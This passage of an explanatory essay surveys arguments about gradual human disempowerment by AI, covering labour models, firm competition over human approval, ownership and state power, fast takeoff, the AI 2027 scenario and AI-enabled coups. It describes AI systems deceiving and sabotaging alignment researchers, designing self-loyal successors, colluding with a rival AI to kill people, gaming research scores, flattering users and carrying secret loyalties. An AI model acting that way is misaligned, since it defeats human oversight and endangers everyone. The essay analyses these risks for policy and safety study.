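The AI improves by the same amount at every step, but employment stays at twelve until AI-only firms become cheaper, and then all twelve jobs disappear at once. Employment can decline smoothly when people and AI work in the same firm. In another of the paper's examples, specialist employment falls continuously from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker) as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3.

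Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. But if real industries behave at all like the table, officials would get no warning from counting jobs and would have to compare the costs of human and AI firms to see the threshold approaching. An abrupt loss might even make intervention easier, since workers whose profession loses its work in one year have more reason to organise than those whose profession shrinks over twenty.

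### No single actor to stop

One part of society can restrain another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks will hold, because the same connections can carry harmful influence. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. An AI company that profits from replacing workers could spend some of that profit lobbying for laws that make replacement easier.

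Using one system to correct another can also shift the problem elsewhere. Income support, for example, can make people depend on the state they need to control. In an invented example, a government gets 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, so a general strike threatens most of its budget. If AI takes over most jobs and taxes on AI companies pay for everyone's income, the share from taxes on work might fall to 5 percent. The government would then lose little revenue in a strike, and it could respond by stopping the income payments.

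David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many people would feel forced to become full-time activists if their only income came from the state. The only way to get richer would be to win a larger payment for their own group. Politics might then be livelier than ever, with much of the energy going into competition between groups of citizens.

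Davidson has suggested a way to loosen this dependence. The state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would eventually live on their own investments, so the state wouldn't have to decide every year to support them. This would make their income safer, but they would still need a government they can hold to account to protect their property. Losing that property would be worse than it is today, because they might have no wages to fall back on.

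Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in culture. A state could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what they see, but this would give it more power over how citizens understand the state. If citizens instead took more direct control of the state, any harmful shift in culture would affect government faster.

There may also be nobody to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that complex, tightly connected systems can fail disastrously even when every part seems to work as intended. Critch's production web is one such failure. Kulveit and colleagues add that many people have ordinary reasons to push in the same direction. AI companies resist rules that would reduce their profits, states compete for economic and military advantage, and some people who love an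 AI companion want others to stop disapproving.

A simple game shows how competition can produce a result that no competitor wants. Two firms use AI to make decisions, and each can require a human to approve each decision or drop that requirement. The profits in the table are invented, and the first number in each cell is Firm A's and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
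|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Firm A drops approval | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If the firms play once, each does better by dropping approval, whatever the other does. If B keeps it, A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 8 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it.

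Real firms compete for years, which gives each a way to punish the other. Suppose that each keeps approval until its rival drops it, then drops it for good. Let w be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the current one. A firm that always cooperates earns 10 in every round, and one that defects earns 14 once and 8 from then on. Cooperation is worthwhile if

10/(1 − w) ≥ 14 + 8w/(1 − w),

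which simplifies to w ≥ 2/3. Each firm will keep human approval, provided it expects the other to do so, if the next round counts at least two thirds as much as this one.

The condition becomes stricter if defection is hard to detect. A firm could keep a manager who clicks "approve" without reading anything, and its rival might take a while to find out. If detection takes k rounds, the condition is w^k ≥ 2/3, so the next round must count at least 82 percent as much as the current one when k is 2, and 90 percent when k is 4.

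The weight a firm gives to the next year also depends on how stable the market is. A firm that thinks it has a 40 percent chance each year of losing everything to a newcomer can't sensibly give the next year a weight above 0.6, however patient it is. In a slow takeoff, competition has time to wear down human control, but firms would probably also have more reason to expect another year of business. This would make it easier for them to cooperate to protect that control.

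A regulator could solve the problem more directly. If it fines firms more than 4 for dropping approval, each firm does better by keeping approval, even in a single round. Both then earn 10, so they might welcome the rule. Two countries in the same position have no regulator above them, although a treaty with inspections could partly substitute for one. The claim that there is no actor to stop is therefore fairly weak within a well-governed country but much stronger between rival states.

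### No affordable way back

Dependence grows because people, suppliers and institutions sensibly adapt to a tool that works. For example, a tax office might start using AI to assess returns. In the first year, it would still have 2,000 trained inspectors, and switching off the AI would delay refunds by a few weeks. By the tenth year, it might have 200 inspectors. Accountants might have replaced their own staff with software that negotiates with the office's AI, and parliament might have passed tax rules that change daily for each business because AI can apply them. If a minister then switched off the AI, the government couldn't collect most of its revenue, so it couldn't pay pensions or the minister's own staff.

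Each adaptation makes it harder to go back. New inspectors could replace the lost skills, but they couldn't apply the new rules by hand. Parliament could simplify the rules, but accountants would still have nobody to prepare the returns. The government would have to reverse all these changes at about the same time, while the people approving the decision still depended on the revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar in social life. Once much of public conversation runs through AI, people who refuse to use it miss more of what others are saying and doing. People might eventually need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. It is much easier to reject a tool that benefits only its user than one that everybody else uses to communicate.

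*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate how long a loss of skill takes to become irreversible. *Policy myopia* is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting less visible, long-term dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select news to attract attention will worsen this habit. On this account, governments will move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and will delegate more decisions to AI because people deliberate slowly. Officials will then lose the practice they need to challenge the AI. Eventually the values developers built into the systems will be out of date, and nobody will have the expertise to change them.

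The model represents human decision-making capacity by C. In a year when officials don't use their own capacity, it changes by

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ the erosion from delegation and α the loss from disuse. Sahoo's main estimates are 0.08 for δ and 0.09 for α. A ministry that delegated everything would lose 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year, and more than half within four years.

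With these estimates, Sahoo expects the threshold of irreversibility to arrive in 15 to 20 years. If capacity erodes slowly, it would take 40 to 50 years, and if it erodes quickly, 8 to 12. Ordinary safeguards, such as a public register of challenges to AI decisions, would delay it by only about 5 to 10 years. Such a register could do harm if it reassures people while AI auditors reject almost every challenge. Sahoo expects protected budgets for prevention to delay the threshold to about 38 years. To preserve human capacity for longer, governments would also have to reserve some decisions for human deliberation and limit the influence of money on politics.

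These dates deserve little confidence. The equation has no term for training or rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, whatever values Sahoo chooses. The model's prediction of eventual loss in all three cases is therefore weak evidence that real institutions couldn't recover. Sahoo argues separately that institutions could rebuild in principle but won't fund it, because the same money would be wanted for emergencies and for AI that already works. This is plausible, but a law or a determined government could change those incentives.

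Sahoo's historical test doesn't settle the matter either. By Sahoo's classification, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo also gives the 2007 figure as 86 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent more than $2 trillion that year. Even if the decline is real, most of it came before governments could have delegated much to modern AI. At most, the decline suggests that emergencies can crowd out prevention for a long time.

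Even the tax office's loss need not be permanent. The country could look for inspectors abroad, reintroduce simple taxes for a few years and, if AI had made it rich, fund a large training programme. But the people who would have to pay for recovery might never agree to.

### Dealing with problems as they appear

Davidson's objection concerns when to act. By the time anyone can see an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, it may be too late to respond, so people need to prepare in advance. Gradual disempowerment unfolds slowly. People will understand it much better once it has begun, and they will have more capable AI to help them, provided that the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging the work. In the most extreme version, in which everybody loses power, everybody will also have an enormous incentive to stop it. Davidson concludes that much of the work on this problem can wait. (Davidson also doubts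 that everyone would lose power if AI systems obeyed their owners.)

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the process has already begun, citing the race to develop AI. Another answer, in the paper, is that gradual disempowerment may damage the means by which societies normally correct their mistakes. If a government waits ten years for better evidence, it may by then have fewer officials who can act on it.

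People may also get less help from AI than Davidson hopes. One sceptic imagines asking a wise and harmless AI whether society is losing control. The AI confirms this and says the remedy is a massive reform of government. It then declines to explain how to bring about that reform, because destabilising the government would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposing view. Companies might stop offering AI that is truthful about the risks, because such AI makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Countries might want proof that each other's AI will keep an agreement, but refuse to let a foreign AI inspect their own for fear of spying. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still thought such an outcome unlikely, since many powerful people would want truthful AI for themselves.

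Waiting is a reasonable plan for only some of the harms. Falling wages hurt people who can complain and vote, and a government can start paying them an income within months. Lost expertise is harder to notice because the work still gets done. The tax office might not discover that its remaining inspectors can't assess a return until the AI fails. It could easily find out earlier by having a sample of returns assessed by hand every year, but it would have to start before the inspectors left. Davidson's argument also relies on gradual change, but in the model by Imas and colleagues, a slow improvement in AI could remove a whole category of jobs at once.

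### Many partial places to act

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also think people can still intervene, and they propose several kinds of action.

Governments could measure the loss of human influence by tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI separately from the shares that go to workers and to owners of capital. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These measures would help make up for the lack of a clear threshold for stepping in, although someone would still have to decide what level of loss warrants action. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, like financial regulators monitoring system-wide risks. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh prefers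 central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation.

Other proposals would limit AI's role through laws, which could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit firms lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and if only some countries adopt the rule, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. In the two-firm game, a fine of 5 deters a firm from defecting when it would gain 4, but not if better AI raises that gain to 40.

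Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence directly. Faster and more representative democratic procedures might let voters keep up with automated government. AI delegates could argue for the people they represent, and rules could require AI systems to produce laws and research that people can understand. Better forecasting might show people where a policy leads before they depend on it. None of these is certain to help. Kulveit and colleagues doubt, for example, that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it could expose the state to manipulation. They call for basic research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests.

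Even without a single decisive moment, people can still step in at several points. A regulator can fine a firm for dropping human approval, a parliament can refuse to pass rules that only AI can apply, and a ministry can keep its inspectors. Each of these would protect only part of what people stand to lose, so it matters whether the protections fail separately or together. Suppose there are ten opportunities to stop the process, each with a 20 percent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If all ten depend on the same weakened government, they may succeed or fail together, and the probability is closer to 20 percent. Losing influence in one area can make it harder to keep in others, which is a reason to expect the lower figure. People could raise the probability by placing some protections outside the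 government's control, in courts, unions, professional bodies and other countries, before they need them.

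## Whether everyone loses power if each AI obeys its owner (2025–2026)

In August 2025 Davidson objected to the whole idea of gradual disempowerment, arguing that people might not need so many protections if they owned AI that did what they wanted. If researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense that each AI obeys its owner, most people would still lose their jobs, but some people would own the AI, collect the income and be able to ask it for honest advice. Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment end in one of two other disasters, either power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Christiano had put a similar challenge to Critch in 2021, but Davidson worked through the economy, culture and the state in turn.

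Both sides accept that human wages may stop mattering. The economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP converges to zero as computing power grows. The two sides disagree about who would get the income instead. Davidson argued that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can add more of them by adding computers, so their pay should fall to roughly what they cost to run. If their pay stays high anyway, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people. Competition also doesn't obviously force anyone to let AI own things. An owner who stops supervising a trading AI to keep up with rivals can still have the profits paid into their own account.

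Davidson's answer on culture follows from his answer on money. AI may write most songs and arguments, but people with money would still choose which ones to pay for. Some would fall for manipulative content, as some already do with short videos. Davidson expected them to do visibly badly and other people to copy those who were flourishing.

Davidson granted that a government which no longer needs its citizens' work may neglect most of them, but somebody would still run it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. Davidson couldn't see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main laboratories would all lose power while truthful, superintelligent assistants were warning them. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and control whatever those systems had won.

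Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson made this guess after a couple of days' reading, without using a model.

A commenter under the original paper reached a similar view by asking which current conditions would have to end for people to lose power. Today, owners of capital are human, can find out what their AI does and can redirect it. Politicians can do the same with the state's AI, and consumers can choose what to watch and read. The commenter asked what, if all this continues, would stop a politician from winning by complaining that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. One of Kulveit's co-authors mostly agreed that these conditions matter, but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them failing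 completely, and expected legal rights for AI to be the first weak point.

### Why half-aligned AI might not last

Gradual disempowerment looks more plausible if alignment succeeds only partly. An AI might do well at work that people can check and badly at work they can't, without wanting to seize power. One example is Christiano's police system that learns to suppress complaints. Davidson accepted this as the most distinctive version of the threat but doubted that AI would stay partly aligned for long.

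During a slow takeoff, people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. At a hundred times human speed, each would do a century's thinking in a year. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, each round of research would produce better-aligned systems to carry out the next. If they were sabotaging the research while pretending to help, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

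Davidson also considered systems that don't sabotage the research but do it only to get a good score, without caring whether it helps. People would probably notice and try to fix them. But alignment might also get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research removes half of an AI's harmful errors in each generation, but the next generation's harder work doubles them. The number of errors would then stay the same. If research removed 60 percent instead, errors would fall by a fifth each generation.

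A slower takeoff could help or hurt. If alignment research advances faster than the problem gets harder, people will have well-aligned AI before they depend on it. If research only keeps pace, the extra years will make people more dependent on AI that remains slightly misaligned. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for systems much more capable than people.

### Twenty companies and flattering AI

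Davidson's attempt at the opposing case, in which companies stop offering truthful AI, is part of a longer story about how everyone could lose power. In the story, about 20 companies across several rival blocs have frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt the models for particular customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it spends some of its effort on its own aims, and people who tolerate this get ahead of people who don't.

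Their beliefs then change to suit their behaviour. Someone whose AI has the goal of making paperclips decides it is not their place to judge. Some people stop caring about what happens in twenty years. Others adopt *successionism*, the view that AI is humanity's rightful successor. Most buyers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing. A minority still wants the truth, but these people dislike the AI industry so much that they start fewer AI companies, and those who do tend to talk themselves into the industry's ideology.

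Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AI that diverts more than 99 percent of what it produces to its own purposes. The people at the top survive, which is partly why they don't stop this. Hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to agree on a remedy, and many of them no longer believe anything is wrong.

The story might still be plausible if alignment were solved, provided that companies able to make truthful AI chose not to sell it and avoided admitting this to their employees. People who insisted on truthful AI might own less than 1 percent of the world's wealth and lose any vote on what humanity does with the rest of the universe.

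Davidson doubted that beliefs would change so much. Cultures often change because older generations die, but they might not die once AI has transformed medicine. AI also has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to other subjects.

### Whether ownership remains control

Davidson's argument depends on owners keeping what they own. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) had already argued that they wouldn't, even in a slow and peaceful takeoff that began with people owning everything. Beren compares these owners to the landowning aristocrats who held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats were well placed to own the factories too, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures or irrelevant.

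According to Beren, they failed partly because most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as mills and railways, and went to newcomers. Buying a small piece of everything would have solved this, but that is very hard to do. Even today an index fund mostly holds established companies, and nobody can buy into every start-up. The best new businesses also may not need much outside money. An industrialist could borrow enough for one factory and pay for the next out of profits.

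Landlords also struggled to charge for uses of land they didn't understand. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus. A factory owner knew much better than the landlord what the same land was worth as a factory site, and kept the difference between that value and the rent. Independent AI agents could also keep and invest such gains. Beren argues that if even 1 percent leaked to newcomers each round, the original owners' share would shrink towards nothing, although they might be richer than ever in absolute terms.

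Readers of the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only surviving families and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A third questioned the analogy with AI, because the aristocrats' managers and competitors worked for themselves, whereas strongly aligned AI would work for its owners. This reader argued that aristocrats with, say, 60 percent of the capital would probably have kept most of it if 60 percent of industrialists and workers had also been devoted to enriching them.

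That reply largely succeeds against the leak, which requires AI agents that keep money for themselves. Beren expects much less commercial demand for such agents than for obedient ones, though mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy might produce them.

Beren also argues, more convincingly, that shareholders have little control over the managers who run their companies and would have even less over AI managers that think faster and know more. Aligning the AI doesn't fully solve this, because it will obey whoever writes its instructions, and small shareholders won't be writing them. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. A commenter replies that property might survive, as one possibility among several, because AI may keep following its developer's specification as it does now. Small shareholders would then depend on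 what the developer had put in that specification.

Duvenaud asks why anyone would keep respecting the owners' claims. In the interview highlights that Wilbin published, he imagines a small group of people who own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but produce nothing in it and don't understand it. Absolute monarchs became figureheads in a similar way. The owners' claims might be challenged only after a long period of cheap goods and luxury flats. Once land or energy became scarce, a family's acre might look like a criminal waste, because the same resources could run perhaps millions of digital minds that seemed more deserving. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive account of how people would lose even a small rent.

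Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) explains that the owners would be relying on the state to enforce their property rights. A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and it has force only while the state can and will enforce it. An economist who assumes that property is secure is therefore also making an assumption about who governs.

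Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) adds that political power depends on what would happen in the worst case, while economists usually study small changes in normal conditions. For example, property depends on courts being committed to punishing thieves even when the punishment costs more than the theft. Efficient choices can weaken a country's position in the worst case. American firms had good reason to buy from the cheapest supplier, but most American military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Ngo says little about AI directly, but the same reasoning applies to owners who let AI run their companies, courts and police. They might earn more every year but have no recourse if the payments stop.

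One reason to expect property rights to last is that they give different parties a stable way to coordinate, as Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). If AI systems owned property too, they would have their own reason to preserve those rights. Some legal scholars also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, so that the systems have less reason to fight people. But Davidson's simplest argument assumes that all income from capital goes to humans, which would no longer be true if AI systems owned property. AI ownership might make each person's property safer while letting the human share of all property fall.

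Kulveit objected in February 2025 that people who expect humans to keep their influence answer worries about the economy by relying on the state, and worries about the state by relying on culture, although all three are coming to need people less at the same time. This objection applies to the part of Davidson's case that relies on the state to tax AI and protect property. It is weaker against the claim that the people who command the state's AI will keep their own power.

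### How hard a few powers would compete

Those people could still lose control if competition forced them to give it up. In the discussion of the original paper, a defender of its argument proposed a model with two teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same while keeping its people in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender predicted that Team A would win but its people would no longer be in charge.

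A critic answered that B's AI could do everything that A's does and leave only the final use of the winnings to people. Keeping them alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes about 1 percent of world output today. Another commenter objected that people want to live as comfortably as they do now, which takes nearly all of today's output. But if output grew a hundredfold, the same standard of living would take about 1 percent of the new total.

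With alignment solved, the critic therefore gave B almost an even chance. Without it, B has to stop and work on safety. Suppose B's head start is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B spends one month on research that has a 50 percent chance of success. B stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, so

P(B wins and keeps control) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

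That is a third of its original chance, which is a large loss, but B suffers it only once. The critic thought this was the root of the disagreement, because the defender expected safety to remain a disadvantage indefinitely.

The extra years of a slow takeoff favour the careless side only if caution weakens the careful side every year, rather than just once. If a careful power gives up 20 percent of its strength once, it stays at 80 percent of its rival's strength however long the competition lasts. If it loses 2 percent a year instead, it falls to 82 percent after ten years and 36 percent after fifty.

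The defender gave a reason why everyone might lose power even if each AI obeyed its owner. An obedient AI could offer to build a successor that would win the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and its owner could accept. If owners accepted five such offers, and nobody disobeyed an order, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 59 percent.

Duvenaud also doubts that good advice is enough. People may see a world war coming and make it more likely by trying to prevent it, and companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone knows this happens. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and allow citizens only a weakened version that wouldn't help them organise against the state. But that possibility supports Davidson's position, because it leaves the people who run the government in power.

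Davidson's objection depends largely on how many powers there are. He expected few enough that their leaders could watch one another and cooperate, as the two firms could when they expected to compete for years. The objection therefore weakens as a takeoff becomes more diffuse, which is when gradual disempowerment was supposed to be the main danger. The evidence at the end of 2026 is mixed. The small gaps between models look more like the story with 20 companies, but the American share of computing power makes control by a few people easier.

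### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Davidson also objected to counting every decision made by AI as lost human influence. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could, in which case refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, like leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old.

Kulveit uses a child to make the opposite point in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. The parents of a five-year-old can usually change what the child wants, sometimes with pressure but often just by explaining the consequences or suggesting something new. AI that understood the world much better than adults do could change adults' wishes just as easily. It might then decide what its owners asked for, even while obeying them perfectly.

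Obedience is also hard to define when an owner wants incompatible things, such as to know about distant dangers and to keep their beliefs undisturbed. One commenter on the original paper noted that an AI that respects the wish for comfort is following its owner's preferences, even if the owner ends up miserable or dead. An AI that prioritizes the owner's more considered wishes might produce a better result, but its developers would have had to choose which wishes count.

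Kulveit also asks whose wishes the AI will serve. A powerful company or government will probably build superintelligence, rather than an individual who wants a faithful representative of their own. By then, years of weaker AI will already have reduced that institution's need for people.

Much depends on whether people can take a decision back, as with the city that lets AI run its hospitals. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* defines autonomy roughly as being able to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. A couple who let AI manage their savings give up only the work of managing them if they can get honest reports, switch to another AI and rely on a court to return their money. If one company supplies the AI, the reports and the court's legal advice, the couple have only what the company allows them. The AI may be equally competent and well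 behaved in both cases.

Some people would accept even a permanent loss of power. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compared AI systems to children, who deserve to control the future after their parents, and thought that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad. Another reader responded by asking to have all of the first reader's possessions.

The same question of values explains most of Duvenaud's probability of doom. In Wilbin's highlights, Duvenaud puts it at 70 to 80 percent by 2100. By doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values, which includes a future where more competitive and fairly interesting beings replace humanity. If he counted the flourishing of such beings as good, his estimate would fall to 5 or 10 percent. The remaining risk is mainly that one stable, dominant power gets its values wrong, which is closer to a unipolar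 failure than to gradual disempowerment.

When asked, Duvenaud didn't divide the 70 to 80 percent between sudden and gradual loss of control, so that estimate can't be compared with Davidson's factor of ten. A commenter under the original paper gave about 40 percent to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration, and about 10 percent to direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. The 40 percent combines two outcomes that Davidson wanted to separate.

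### What is left if Davidson is right

Most people would lose their influence even if each AI obeyed its owner. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI that replaces labour also makes existing powers more effective and harder to remove. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality under full automation, unless the rich become unusually generous. Very rich investors, such as a sultan, can buy into private AI companies more easily than small savers can.

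Davidson found it much more convincing that markets, competition and cultural change would gradually disempower most people while a few owners and rulers stayed in control. This wouldn't require an AI-enabled coup. A nurse who had lost her job and any influence over the government might not care that a few people still held power. But it would affect what could be done for her, because identifiable people could reverse the process. The premise that there is no one to stop would then be false, and the problem would be that these people were benefiting from the process.

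Everyone, including the owners, would lose power only if AI stayed partly misaligned through years of research or competition kept putting those who are cautious at a disadvantage. Duvenaud thinks something would probably interrupt either process before it finished. He thinks the most likely future is one where people become somewhat disempowered, and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover follows.

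## Whether a fast takeoff avoids the problem or exchanges it for another (2023–2026)

If takeoff were fast from the start, the slow loss of influence that Duvenaud expects might never happen. If AI went from human-level to far beyond it in ten weeks, for example, a ministry would not have time to lose its inspectors gradually. But a fast takeoff might replace gradual disempowerment with an immediate loss of control, or only postpone it until the takeoff is over. It could also end in a takeover in most cases and a delayed loss of influence in the rest.

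### Too little time to become dependent

A fast takeoff would arguably avoid gradual disempowerment because two of the four premises would fail. Institutions would have no time to reorganise around AI, so people could still take decisions back. If capability doubled every month, a head start would probably also put one project far ahead, and that project could end the competition that makes owners hand decisions over to AI. A company without rivals would lose little by waiting for its human board to make decisions at a weekly meeting.

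How much time institutions get depends on the shape of the takeoff as well as its length. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Better AI does better research, so most of the progress comes late. The table uses Gan's formula to show when AI reaches each quarter of the total gain on the model's capability index.

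| Share of the way | Months since the start |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0 |
| 50% | 15.1 |
| 75% | 17.0 |
| 100% | 18.0 |

A tax office that started using AI in month 3 would probably still have most of its inspectors in month 18. The office would also have spent most of that time adapting to AI that became obsolete within weeks. A rival following the same path six months behind would be only 29 percent of the way when the leader finished, which would give the leader a good chance to end the competition. (The follower in Gan's model does better, because it also copies the leader.)

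But several projects might finish within weeks of one another. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were almost equally capable in October 2026. If they stayed that close through a fast takeoff, the companies would still compete afterwards, with much stronger AI and no more experience of controlling it. AI could also spread quickly, as in Critch's flash economy. A fast takeoff avoids gradual disempowerment only if it stays inside one project or ends before anyone depends on the results.

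A fast takeoff that avoided gradual disempowerment would be little improvement if it led to something worse. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to fast takeoffs, and opposes a pause partly because it might lead to a fast takeoff.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known story of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research, and within about a year its AI goes from writing code better than any person to superintelligence. One of the models, Agent-4, appears to be deceiving the researchers trying to align it. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it while China is only months behind.

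In one ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. The successor gives excellent advice, so the government hands it more and more authority. It manages the loss of jobs so well that people hardly mind being replaced. It then reaches a secret understanding with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

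In the other ending, the committee slows down. Researchers catch Agent-4 sabotaging their work, shut it down and build new models whose reasoning they can read. These models also become superintelligent, but they obey. The American government has pooled the computing power of rival companies, so the committee that stopped a misaligned AI now controls the most powerful system in the country.

The first ending is a sudden takeover by the definition used here, because one identifiable AI has planned it from early on. Yet more than two years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the killings, and in that time people voluntarily hand over decisions, much as they do in Christiano's Part I. In 2027 they could have reversed course by switching off Agent-4. By 2030 they no longer could, but the only visible sign of this would have been that nobody wanted to. Dependence helps the AI win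 even in this fast takeoff, though it develops within a few years and serves the AI's plan.

The second ending avoids takeover but concentrates power in a handful of people. Everyone else's future then depends on how those people behave and whether they ever give up control.

The scenario is limited as evidence. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. All the authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for such a takeoff, but that is little evidence of how likely either ending is.

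### Coups with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a state. A coup now needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI that can do their jobs would remove that need.

Davidson and colleagues described three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to its user. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which those models might pass on when they helped train their successors. A government could then install such models throughout its army without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. Finally, a few people could have exclusive use of AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else still has last year's models.

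Speed matters most for exclusive use. A three-month lead gives a company's executives little advantage when AI improves slowly, but it could be decisive at the end of Gan's takeoff, when half the progress takes three months. The other routes depend on AI being used in the army or the civil service, so a takeoff lasting a few weeks might not leave enough time for them.

Most of the proposed protections have to be in place beforehand. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors could search models for secret loyalties, and several bodies could share access to the strongest systems. None of these requires predicting which official or executive will attempt a coup.

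So a fast takeoff may replace gradual disempowerment with one of two other failures, depending largely on alignment. The main danger is AI takeover if developers can't align the strongest AI, and misuse by whoever gives it orders if they can.

### A few laboratories to stop

A fast takeoff does give governments specific places to intervene, because a few companies train the strongest models, in data centres that inspectors could visit. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that limiting the use of AI throughout society would be far harder than pausing its development, because every firm, person and country that gained from using it would have to hold back. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought the American government could already make its companies slow down with little preparation.

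Modest steps would delay AI development only slightly, however. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model from Lifland's group and estimated a delay of about four months for superintelligence (ASI). The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic also postponed one large training run by six weeks, but Lifland's modelling suggests this delays dangerous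 capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues.

A government that slows only its own AI companies could make a catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's simulations, which uses illustrative inputs, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if the rival is ignored. When the simulation includes an unrestrained rival, the same cap raises the chance that either side causes one from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader near the end of the takeoff, so the rival catches up just when both systems are most dangerous.

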